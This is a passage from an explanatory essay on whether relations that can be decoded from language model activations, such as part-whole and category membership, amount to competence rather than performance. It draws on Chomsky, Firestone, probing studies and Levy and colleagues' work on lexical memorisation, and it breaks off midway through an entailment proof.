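# Performance and competence in language models: when decodable information about relations counts as understanding

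## What does it mean to read a relation off a language model?

A language model is a computer system that predicts words. While it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and since the mid-2010s researchers have trained small classifiers on those lists to find out what information they contain. Such a classifier can often recover how two concepts relate, such as that a dog is a kind of animal, that a wheel is part of a car, or that a stove is for cooking. It is unclear whether this means the model grasps what it is for one thing to be part of another, since patterns in which words occur together might be enough to sort the examples.

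Two terms that Noam Chomsky brought into linguistics in the 1960s frame the dispute. *Performance* is how well a system's behaviour meets a task's standard of success. *Competence* is the underlying knowledge or capacity that would let it meet that standard under good conditions.

### From text to activation vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model by what it computes: given the words so far, a probability for each possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For common English words the two mostly coincide.)

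The model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one position in the text to another. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each adds its output to a running total:

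vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

In the text "A wheel is part of a", the vector at the final "a" starts out as little more than the embedding of a very common word. Attention can then bring in information from "wheel" and "part of", and the MLPs can transform the result. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next word, ideally with "car" near the top. An *activation vector* is the list of numbers at one layer and position. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research, has twelve layers, and each vector has 768 numbers.

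The arithmetic inside the layers depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the main phase, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a learning procedure changes the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. This happens many billions of times. During its training, BERT instead guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on masked language models.

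Nobody tells the model about relations in either case, but the text contains evidence of them. One of the textbook's examples is "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", where the missing word is "flowers". Learning to predict this word well, here and in thousands of similar sentences, pushes a model to record something about roses being flowers.

The model may have recorded only a *distributional regularity*, a statistical pattern in where words occur or which other words they occur near. Such patterns can be very informative. A reader who has seen "hard" near "decision" and "steep hill", and then sees "difficult" near the same words, can work out that "hard" and "difficult" have similar meanings. But "driver" and "road" occur frequently near "car", just as "wheel" does, and neither is part of a car. Proximity alone could therefore make "car" a good guess after "wheel" without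 settling how the two are connected. We should not draw too sharp a contrast between the pattern and the relation, however, because the frame "is part of" is itself a distributional pattern, and a model whose weights reflect that frame across a great many objects may have partly captured the relation.

*Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. The examples might be a few thousand word pairs, each with the name of its relation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same text produces different activation vectors afterwards. If researchers find relations neatly arranged in those vectors, the arrangement may come from the labels rather than from pretraining.

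### Relations and properties

A relation is a way two things are connected. The three examples at the start come from *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025), a study of how BERT represents pairs of concepts. Dog and animal have a taxonomic relation (category membership), wheel and car have a mereological one (part and whole), and stove and cooking have a functional one.

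In *Structure-Mapping*, a theory of analogy, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) represents knowledge as predicates applied to objects. A property, which Gentner calls an attribute, takes one object, as in LARGE(x), while a relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). The order matters in PART-OF(wheel, car), because PART-OF(car, wheel) is false.

Gentner claims that an analogy carries relations, but not attributes, from one domain to another. When someone compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system, the listener is meant to infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Likewise, in "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first. Replacing 2 and 4 with 200 and 400 makes the analogy no worse, even though 3 presumably has more in common with 2 than with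 200. Counting shared features therefore cannot explain why the analogy works.

This sets a fairly demanding standard for having the concept of a relation. An *abstract relational concept* is a representation of a relation that stays the same whichever things are related and however the case is worded. People seem to acquire such concepts partly by comparing cases. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), comparing two cases makes their shared structure more noticeable, and the learner may keep that structure as an abstract schema, especially if it is given a name.

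Counting slots also shows how a classifier can label wheel and car correctly as part and whole without any information about how they are connected. "Wheel" has a one-slot property, roughly being the sort of thing that is usually a component, and a classifier that detects only this property will still label the pair correctly.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activation vectors to predict some property of the input. They run the model on many examples, save the vectors from one layer, attach the correct labels themselves, and fit the classifier to the labeled vectors. The model's weights do not change.

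The most common probe is logistic regression. For two classes and a vector with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, it computes a score

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and converts the score into a probability

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each number counts for or against the first class, and b shifts the total. In their chapter on the method, Jurafsky and Martin use a decision boundary of 0.5, so the classifier outputs yes if the probability is above 0.5 and no otherwise. Training finds values of w₁, w₂ and b that make the correct labels probable.

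As an invented example, suppose a model produces the following vectors for six word pairs, and training the probe to pick out part–whole pairs gives w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0 and b = 0.

| Word pair | Correct label | x₁ | x₂ | z | P(part–whole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel, car | part–whole | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.95 |
| petal, rose | part–whole | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| paw, dog | part–whole | 1 | −6 | 3 | 0.95 |
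| taxi, vehicle | category | −1 | 6 | −3 | 0.05 |
| rose, flower | category | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| dog, animal | category | −1 | −6 | −3 | 0.05 |

The probe classifies all six pairs correctly, but this means little because it was trained on them. With 768 numbers per vector instead of two, a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of six pairs. Researchers test the probe on pairs they kept out of training. If the vector for "handle, cup" is (0.4, 2), the score is 1.2 and the probability 0.77, so the probe correctly classifies the pair as part–whole. When a probe does better than chance on such new pairs, the relation is *decodable* from the vectors. With three or more relations, the probe computes a score for each in the same way and picks the relation with the highest score.

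Showing that information can be decoded from a language model is a modest finding. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may mostly detect which word is present, and get the category right because particular words go with particular categories. The same concern applies to probes for relations.

A probe's accuracy measures the probe's success rather than the model's. The probe has its own weights, researchers choose its labels, and nobody asks the model a question. If a probe scores 90% on part–whole pairs, the model itself might do better or worse on the corresponding questions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's internal vectors when the model's output was a fabrication. The use of "performance" in the literature can obscure this distinction. Gawin,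 for example, defines it as the success of a classifier trained on BERT's vectors, which is different from the success of BERT's own answers.

### Five claims that are easy to run together

When someone writes that a language model "knows" that wheels are parts of cars, they could have any of these in mind:

1. The model answers correctly when asked.
2. An outside classifier can recover the relation from the model's activation vectors.
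3. Vectors for pairs with the same relation lie close together.
4. The model uses the information in producing its output.
5. The relation carries over to new cases.

Each can hold without the next.

A model may correctly complete "A wheel is part of a" with "car" because the two words often occur together, even though nothing in its vectors distinguishes part–whole pairs from other pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes a result that gives this possibility some support. Park and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA2 7B, a model from Meta, and found a consistent direction in the vector space from one member of a pair to the other for gender, plurals, and countries and their capitals, but not for part and whole.

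Still, a failure to decode information is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The same survey describes work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones in the model's vectors reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The vectors already contained the information, but the first labels did not match how it was encoded.

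In the table above, the relation is decodable even though pairs that share it don't lie close together. x₁ tracks the relation and x₂ tracks the topic (vehicles, plants or animals), and the differences in topic are much larger. The nearest neighbour of "wheel, car" is "taxi, vehicle", at a distance of 2, while the nearest part–whole pair is 6 away. On average, two pairs with the same relation are 8 apart, and two pairs with different relations only about 6.2. The probe still separates the two relations perfectly because it can give topic a weight of zero. It only needs a boundary between the two groups, and neither group has to be compact for one to exist.

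Suppose the vectors for "wheel, car", "petal, rose" and "paw, dog" do cluster at some middle layer. Later layers may never use what these vectors share. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which remains in the vector but plays no further part. The model could still produce "car" through a simple association between "wheel" and "car". To find out, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes, because measuring the vectors more carefully can't show whether later layers use the shared information.

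Finally, a model might use part–whole information about wheels and cars, so that altering the relevant part of the vector changes its answer, but have such information only for objects whose parts people often write about. If a prompt stated that a blicket is part of a dax, both invented words, the model could fail to infer that a dax has a blicket. It would then have something closer to a store of facts about cars than a concept of parthood.

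A claim on the list can also be true when an earlier one is false. Suppose the later layers of our imaginary model read x₁ and ignore x₂. The model would then use the relation, and might well extend it to new pairs, even though pairs with the same relation lie far apart. Gawin defines relational competence by the third claim, that pairs sharing a relation should be close together in the vector space. Our imaginary model lacks competence by that definition, but it may have it by a definition based on whether the model uses the relation and extends it to new pairs.

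## Where does the distinction between competence and performance come from, and does it apply to machines?

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defines competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Linguists needed the distinction because they want to describe the knowledge but can observe only its use, and recordings of natural speech contain false starts, slips and sentences that speakers change halfway through.

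Chomsky imagines an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly, lives in a community where everyone speaks alike, and never runs short of memory, gets distracted or makes a random error. This person's behaviour would reflect competence directly. Real people's behaviour also depends on memory, attention and much else, so the linguist has to infer competence from it.

In Chomsky's account, linguistic competence is mostly unconscious knowledge. Every speaker has internalised a generative grammar, a system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence of the language, but speakers may be unable to state the rules or may state them wrongly. The grammar also does not explain how anyone produces or understands a sentence in real time, which is the task of a theory of performance.

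### A grammatical sentence that readers cannot follow

The last of these three sentences is a slightly shortened version of one of Chomsky's examples:

1. The man is my friend.
2. The man who the boy pointed out is my friend.
3. The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend.

Most readers get lost in sentence 3 somewhere around "recognized pointed out", even though it requires no more grammar than sentence 2. In English, a speaker can attach a relative clause to a noun phrase. Sentence 2 has one attached to "the man", and sentence 3 has another attached to "the boy". The meaning is ordinary too. Some students recognised a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is my friend.

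The sentence is hard to read because the reader meets three subjects (the man, the boy, the students) before any verb, and must then match the verbs to them in reverse order. "Recognized" goes with the students, "pointed out" with the boy, and "is" with the man. Chomsky calls such a sentence grammatical but not very acceptable, where "acceptable" means natural and immediately comprehensible without working it out on paper. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance.

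A limit on memory explains why nested relative clauses are hard better than a rule of English against stacking them. Such a rule would also exclude "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese," which is easy because each clause comes at the end, so none interrupts another. A limit on how often a speaker may apply the same rule would exclude too little, since sentences can become just as hard through different rules, each applied once. Chomsky cites results showing that a device with a fixed amount of memory can process end-stacked clauses without limit, while nested ones eventually exceed its capacity.

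### Can any evidence count against a competence?

This way of explaining failures can look too convenient, because a theorist who can always use it never has to give up a claim about competence. The theorist can blame memory when speakers reject a sentence that the theory counts as grammatical, and can call it a slip when they produce one that the theory counts as ungrammatical.

The usual reply is that a theory of competence must make predictions of its own. The standard references for this reply are Zenon Pylyshyn's *The Role of Competence Theories in Cognitive Psychology* (1973) and David Kaufer's *The Competence/Performance Distinction in Linguistic Theory* (1979). If memory is what makes nested clauses hard to understand, sentences of the same length without nesting should be easy, each extra level of nesting should make comprehension harder, and pencil and paper should help. If none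 of these predictions held, the appeal to memory would only protect the theory from counterevidence.

Chomsky comes closer to an excuse elsewhere. He suggests that nesting a phrase inside another of the same type, as in sentence 3, makes a sentence even harder to understand than nesting it inside a phrase of a different type. This doesn't follow from limited memory alone, so he adds the assumption that listeners have a separate procedure for each type of phrase and cannot easily start one again before it has finished. He presents this as plausible rather than established. We have little reason to believe it if it explains only the observation that prompted it. It would gain support if, for example, people also had trouble starting other mental routines again before finishing them.

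The same discipline applies to claims about language models. A researcher who says that a model has the concept of parthood but fails a test because the question was confusing should expect the model to succeed when the question is clear, including on objects that appear rarely or never in its training data. A sceptic who attributes the model's successes to word patterns should likewise be able to say in which cases those patterns will stop producing correct answers.

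### Infants, a chimpanzee and image classifiers

The distinction spread from linguistics to the study of infants and animals, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply it to machines too. Two systems can perform equally well for different reasons, so a system may succeed without the competence. They can also perform differently despite similar competences, because each works under its own constraints. Firestone thinks researchers who compare people with machines have largely neglected this possibility.

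Infants seem to know that unsupported objects fall. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Yet babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall, so an observer might conclude that they lack this knowledge. Perhaps they drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

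Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak English, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. This made lack of competence a much better explanation for chimpanzees' failure to learn English.

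Firestone finds both patterns in machine vision. Some image classifiers confidently label visual noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for a meaningless picture, so these labels are weaker evidence than they seem that machine vision is nothing like ours. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, the people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

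In another case, which involved a relation, Firestone concluded that the failure did reflect missing competence. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks learned some other relations well, such as whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on same and different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found no superficial constraint that could explain the failure, since the pictures were plain and people and networks chose between the same two answers. These networks were of an older type, and their failure tells us little about today's language models, but it is still worth following Firestone in looking for innocent explanations before concluding that a system lacks a competence.

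*Performance and Competence*, a blog post, reports a point that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has long made. When a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume that they can perform many others, because we know from long experience that human abilities tend to come together. A machine may perform the same task and fail at closely related ones. For example, if a person correctly explains that a petal is part of a rose, we assume they also know that the rose is not part of the petal, but we have to check whether a language model does.

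### Knowing a language and knowing about wheels

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. The distinction is based partly on evidence that language and reasoning rely on different regions of the human brain. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

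"A wheel is part of a car" and "A car is part of a wheel" are equally good English. Knowing which is true takes functional competence, not just formal competence, so a model's fluency is poor evidence about its grasp of parthood.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had largely acquired formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at reasoning, so this judgment can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

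### A definition that does not mention knowledge

Chomsky and Firestone both define competence as a kind of knowledge. This definition may lead a sceptic to decide too early whether machines have competence. If only creatures with minds can know things, then a language model has no competence, however well it performs.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) avoid the problem by defining both terms through a task's standard of success. Competence is the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under fair testing conditions". For parthood, the standard might be to say correctly which of two things is part of the other. Researchers can investigate whether a model can do this without first deciding whether it knows anything in the human sense. Similar definitions are older than the debate about language models. *Second-Order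 Systematicity of Associative Learning* (2016) defines competence as roughly what one can do under favorable conditions, and points out that someone whose view is blocked still has the ability to read.

Chomsky used "performance" to mean the use of language, including slips, but here it means something closer to a score.

In the preprint, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote "ideal conditions", which they changed to "fair conditions" in the published version. Ideal conditions could include a test whose correct answers all happen to be very common words, which a model that favours common words would pass by luck. The published version explicitly excludes such cases. Fair conditions are those in which the mechanisms behind the competence can operate without interference from auxiliary factors, which are things outside the competence that lower performance on the test.

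This brings back the old worry about shielding. To know whether a test was fair, we need to know which mechanisms belong to the competence and which get in the way, and if we already knew that, we would have little need for the test. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from a rough idea of the ability, look for the mechanisms behind it, and revise the idea in light of what they find. That seems reasonable, provided that researchers don't call a test unfair just because the model failed it.

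### Sorted vectors and working capacities

Studies that use probes sometimes mean something much narrower by competence, as Gawin does. Here are the definitions side by side.

| Source | What competence is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky | A speaker's knowledge of the rules of a language | Judgements by speakers that conflict with the rules and that limits on memory or attention don't explain |
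| Firestone | The internal knowledge that explains a capacity | Failure that persists after researchers allow for the system's constraints |
| Mahowald and colleagues | Formal: knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional: the ability to use language in the world | Formal: persistent errors of grammar. Functional: persistent errors of fact, reasoning or social understanding |
| Millière and Rathkopf | The computational capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions | Failure under fair conditions |
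| Gawin | Closeness of vectors for pairs that share a relation | Vectors for such pairs that lie no closer together than others |

Only Gawin's definition concerns how a system arranges its internal states. Chomsky is quite demanding about what a speaker must have internalised, but even he does not say how the speaker stores it.

An example from arithmetic shows how much the last two rows can differ. Suppose a program adds numbers column by column, as children learn to at school. To add 19 and 6, it adds 9 and 6, writes 5 and carries 1. To add 20 and 5, it carries nothing. The two sums have the same answer, but the program passes through different states to reach it, and someone inspecting those states would not find them grouped by answer. The program can still add any two numbers. A table of a thousand memorised sums, sorted by answer, puts 19 + 6 beside 20 + 5 but can't give the answer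 to a sum it doesn't contain. In their preprint, Millière and Rathkopf likewise argue that a model relying on a giant lookup table would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases.

The column program has the capacity but not the grouping, and the table is the reverse. So knowing whether BERT's vectors cluster by relation is not enough to settle whether BERT could meet a standard for recognising parts and wholes.

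Geometry may still be relevant evidence. Later layers tend to process nearby vectors similarly, so a model that put all part–whole pairs in one region could more easily apply what it had learned from old pairs to new ones. Only experiments can show whether a given model does this.

### What can language models tell linguists about competence?

Linguists disagree about whether language models have the kind of competence Chomsky described. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to many commentaries on one of their earlier articles. They think that models have learned a good deal of linguistic structure and show how a system quite unlike the ones linguists had imagined can learn it. They do not think that models replace linguistic theory, which they regard as the best available account of human linguistic competence.

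Futrell and Mahowald mainly argue against what they call the String Statistics Strawman. According to this argument, language depends on hierarchical structure, but models train on strings of words, and statistics about strings cannot capture that structure, so models cannot have linguistic competence. Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion because what a system learns from does not determine what it can represent. Children learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds.

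This shows that models could represent structure, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Forming questions is a good test. "The student who can swim is tired" becomes "Is the student who can swim tired?" The verb of the main clause moves to the front. Moving the first verb in the string would give the ungrammatical "Can the student who swim is tired?" A learner who has seen only simple sentences might adopt either rule. Futrell and Mahowald describe work by McCoy and colleagues (2018), in which recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. The earlier failure therefore did not reveal a limit on what networks can learn from strings.

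In the lecture *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell (2026) describes an intervention experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), who found a vector that corresponds to "plural" on English subject nouns. Adding this vector to a model's activations changed the form of the verb the model produced, and the same vector worked in other languages. The model therefore uses the information in the vector.

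A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one, which makes it hard to judge grammatical competence from output. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. According to Futrell, a string's probability reflects plausibility and performance constraints as well as grammar, much as a person's reaction to a sentence does. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible. GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" roughly three times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Over many such pairs, the effects of individual words should average out.

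Some of the commentators remain unconvinced. Bolhuis and colleagues, whom Futrell and Mahowald quote, call language models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on an internal system that generates hierarchical structures of thought. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A grammar whose rules have probabilities is an example.

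Murphy and colleagues hold that models pick up statistical regularities but miss the principles of linguistic structure. One of their tests asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, if "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, admit that they were unsure how to answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer. Neither result is much evidence about grammar. Chomsky himself warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge may be wrong, and Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, observes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements of this kind.

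The linguist Philip Resnik raises a harder objection. Suppose aliens learned to produce human language by reading everything people had ever written. Why should we expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours? Futrell and Mahowald reply that studying the aliens would still be instructive, just as a dolphin scientist would learn something about catching prey by studying sharks, which do it by a different mechanism. They also concede that the structures inside models are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. But Resnik's aliens do speak the language, and his objection gives no reason to deny that they are competent in it. He objects only to treating their competence as a guide to ours. Similarly, a language model could have an abstract concept of parthood that works quite differently from a person's.

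## Can a classifier name relations correctly without any concept of them?

Yes. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) examined classifiers that appeared to recognise when one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "cat". It found that the classifiers were detecting category words. Given "animal" as the category, they tended to output yes whether the other word was "cat" or "banana".

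These classifiers used an older kind of vector than a transformer's activations. Each word had a single vector, the same in every sentence, that summarised which words occur near it in Wikipedia. To represent a pair of words, researchers joined their vectors end to end or subtracted one from the other. They then trained a classifier on labelled pairs, much as one trains a probe.

### How a word's neighbours give away its role

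English has many phrases like "animals such as cats". Researchers call them Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who used them in 1992 to find category words in text. Suppose a program goes through a large text and counts each word's neighbours. When it reads "animals such as cats", it adds one to the count for "such" directly after "animal" and one to the count for "such" two places before "cat". Over many sentences, category words get high counts for "such" on their right and for "any" and "other" on their left. A classifier trained on labelled pairs gives these counts a large weight. "Vehicle" also has high counts, so the classifier outputs yes when a new pair has "vehicle" in the second slot.

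However, the counts contain one fact about "animal" and a separate one about "cat", so the classifier receives no record that the two words occurred in the same phrase. Levy and colleagues found traces of Hearst patterns among the most heavily weighted features in all five of their datasets.

The words around a part's name can also identify it as a part. In one of the datasets, 77% of the positive pairs had some relation other than category membership, such as chair and legs or coat and warmth. The informative neighbouring words in that dataset included "of" just after the word and "their" just before it, as in "legs of" and "their legs". These clues would be enough for a classifier to use the shortcut described earlier, detecting only that "wheel" names a component.

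### Guessing from the second word

The five datasets consist of word pairs with a yes-or-no label. The BLESS and Baroni datasets are about category membership, and the other three cover looser kinds of inference, such as from flu to fever. Levy and colleagues first trained classifiers that received only the identity of the second word, encoded as a list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. These classifiers had no information about meaning, so they could learn only that pairs ending in certain words, such as "animal", were usually positive in training. Levy and colleagues call this *lexical memorisation*. They then added information about the words' typical neighbours to see how much it helped.

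The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts). A perfect score is 1. The fourth column gives the score for accepting every pair, which depends only on the share of pairs that are correct.

| Dataset | Pairs | Positive | Accept every pair | Identity of second word only | Neighbour information added |
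|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 30% | .46 | .346 | .437 |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 9% | .17 | .960 | .960 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 50% | .67 | .638 | .802 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 54% | .70 | .644 | .747 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 7% | .14 | .302 | .370 |

On BLESS, memorising second words was enough for a score of .960, and information about neighbours added nothing. The dataset reuses the same few category words. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) counted only 129 different ones in 1,185 of its category pairs.

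The other rows are weaker evidence against the classifiers. The Baroni dataset's negative pairs are reshuffled positive ones, so the same category words appear in both and memorising them doesn't help. Neighbour information raises the score on this dataset by 16 points. On Kotlerman, neither classifier does better than accepting every pair. Memorisation therefore fully explains the success on BLESS and much of the modest success on the Levy dataset, but this experiment is largely inconclusive for the other three.

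Levy and colleagues blocked memorisation with a *lexical split*, in which no test word appears in the training data. They divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and discarded every pair that mixed the two, about half of each dataset. The best score on BLESS fell from .960 to .665. Memorised words cannot explain the remaining score, but a classifier that received only the second word's vector still scored .637. On four of the five datasets, the second word alone came within five points of the best classifier. A classifier not trained on "vehicle" can still accept it because the word's vector resembles those of "animal" and "tool".

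Levy and colleagues then took the correct pairs in the test data and recombined their words, keeping each word in its slot. From banana–fruit and dog–animal, for instance, one gets banana–animal and dog–fruit, which are false. If a classifier recognises the relation, it should accept the original pairs and reject the new ones. Across all their classifiers and datasets, the share of mismatched pairs accepted (the match error) was close to

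match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. This is much stronger evidence than the F1 scores, because a system that only detects category words should classify these pairs differently from one that recognises category membership.

### Why a linear classifier cannot link the two words

There is a mathematical reason for this failure. One of the classifiers was a support vector machine, which compares a new pair with stored training pairs and adds up the similarities, each with its own weight. The formula for similarity is called a kernel. The simplest kernel multiplies matching numbers in two vectors and adds the products, an operation written with a dot. Call the new pair (x, y) and a stored pair (xs, ys). When the vectors in each pair are joined end to end, the numbers in x line up with those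 in xs and the numbers in y with those in ys, so

K = x·xs + y·ys

The formula compares the first word of the new pair with the first word of the old pair, and does the same for the second words. It has no term x·y, which would compare the two words of the new pair with each other.

As an invented example, give each word three numbers for how often it occurs in contexts to do with fruit, in contexts to do with animals, and next to phrases like "such as":

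- banana and apple: (1, 0, 0)
- dog and cat: (0, 1, 0)
- fruit: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- animal: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The stored training pairs are apple–fruit and cat–animal, both correct and equally weighted.

| New pair | Similarity to apple–fruit | Similarity to cat–animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana, fruit | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 | 2.64 |
| dog, animal | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.64 |
| banana, animal | 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.64 |
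| banana, dog | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.60 |

If the classifier accepts totals above 2, it accepts both correct pairs and rejects banana–dog, but it also wrongly accepts banana–animal, which has the same total as banana–fruit. The missing term would have separated these two pairs, because banana·fruit is 0.6 and banana·animal is 0.

However much training data it has, any linear classifier that uses joined vectors gives a score that is one number depending on the first word plus another depending on the second. The scores for banana–fruit and dog–animal therefore add up to the same total as those for banana–animal and dog–fruit. If both correct pairs score above the threshold, at least one wrong pair must too. Subtracting the vectors instead of joining them does not help, because the score is still a sum of one number for each word.

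Levy and colleagues' claim that polynomial kernels have the same flaw seems too strong. Squaring the kernel produces the product (x·xs)(y·ys), which is large only when both words resemble those of the same training pair. In the example, banana–fruit would then score about 4.4 and banana–animal about 3.7. Levy and colleagues also built a kernel that includes x·y. It lowered match error to 0.618 times recall, but F1 scores improved only modestly on some datasets and fell on others.

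The proof applies to a probe on a language model if researchers run the two words through the model separately and join the results. It does not apply to a probe on the vector at the end of "A wheel is part of a car", because attention may already have combined information from both words. A linear probe could then detect something about how the words are related, though it could also rely on "wheel" alone.

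### Did the classifiers learn anything general?

Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, agree that a linear classifier scores the two words separately, but they doubt that it simply memorises words. They looked for the vocabulary items closest to the weights their classifier had learned for the category slot, and few of these came from the training data. When they compared the weights with contexts, the closest matches were mostly Hearst patterns. For the BLESS dataset, all six of the closest contexts were phrases with "such as". The classifier had learned a general sign that a word names a category from only word vectors and yes-or-no labels.

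Roller and Erk then built a classifier that also measures how similar the two words are. On the Baroni data it scored .901, compared with .794 for the plain classifier on joined vectors. Removing the similarity measure lowered the score there by about ten points, as expected when the negative pairs are reshuffled positive ones. But a word can be related to a category word without naming a member of that category. "Leash" is related to "animal", for example, but a leash is not an animal.

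Shwartz and colleagues suspected that the scores Levy and colleagues reported dropped under a lexical split because the training sets were too small. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training. With this larger split, scores did not fall dramatically. They suggest that a classifier may learn which regions of the vector space contain category words. For example, "device" was in the training data, and "appliance", which has a similar vector, was in the test data.

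Their best classifier still failed on mismatched pairs. They added 139 such pairs to the BLESS test data, including rifle–animal and salmon–weapon, and the classifier accepted 121. Its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs (1 if all are correct) fell from .995 to .575.

The same test gave a different result for a measure that requires no labelled examples. This measure combines the similarity of two words with the extent to which the broader word shares the narrower word's contexts. Its score rose from .818 to .882 when Shwartz and colleagues added the mismatched pairs. The measure uses only counts of neighbouring words, so those counts did contain some information about how the two words were connected. But rifle–animal is easy to reject, since the words have little to do with each other.

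### Can text contain enough information about meaning?

Levy and colleagues suspected that counts of a single word's neighbours may lack the information needed to tell how two words relate. Language models learn from richer statistics, including which sentences follow which. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, these statistics determine which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", so entailment includes cases of category membership.

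The simplest version of the proof assumes speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. In other words, after saying x, a speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x.

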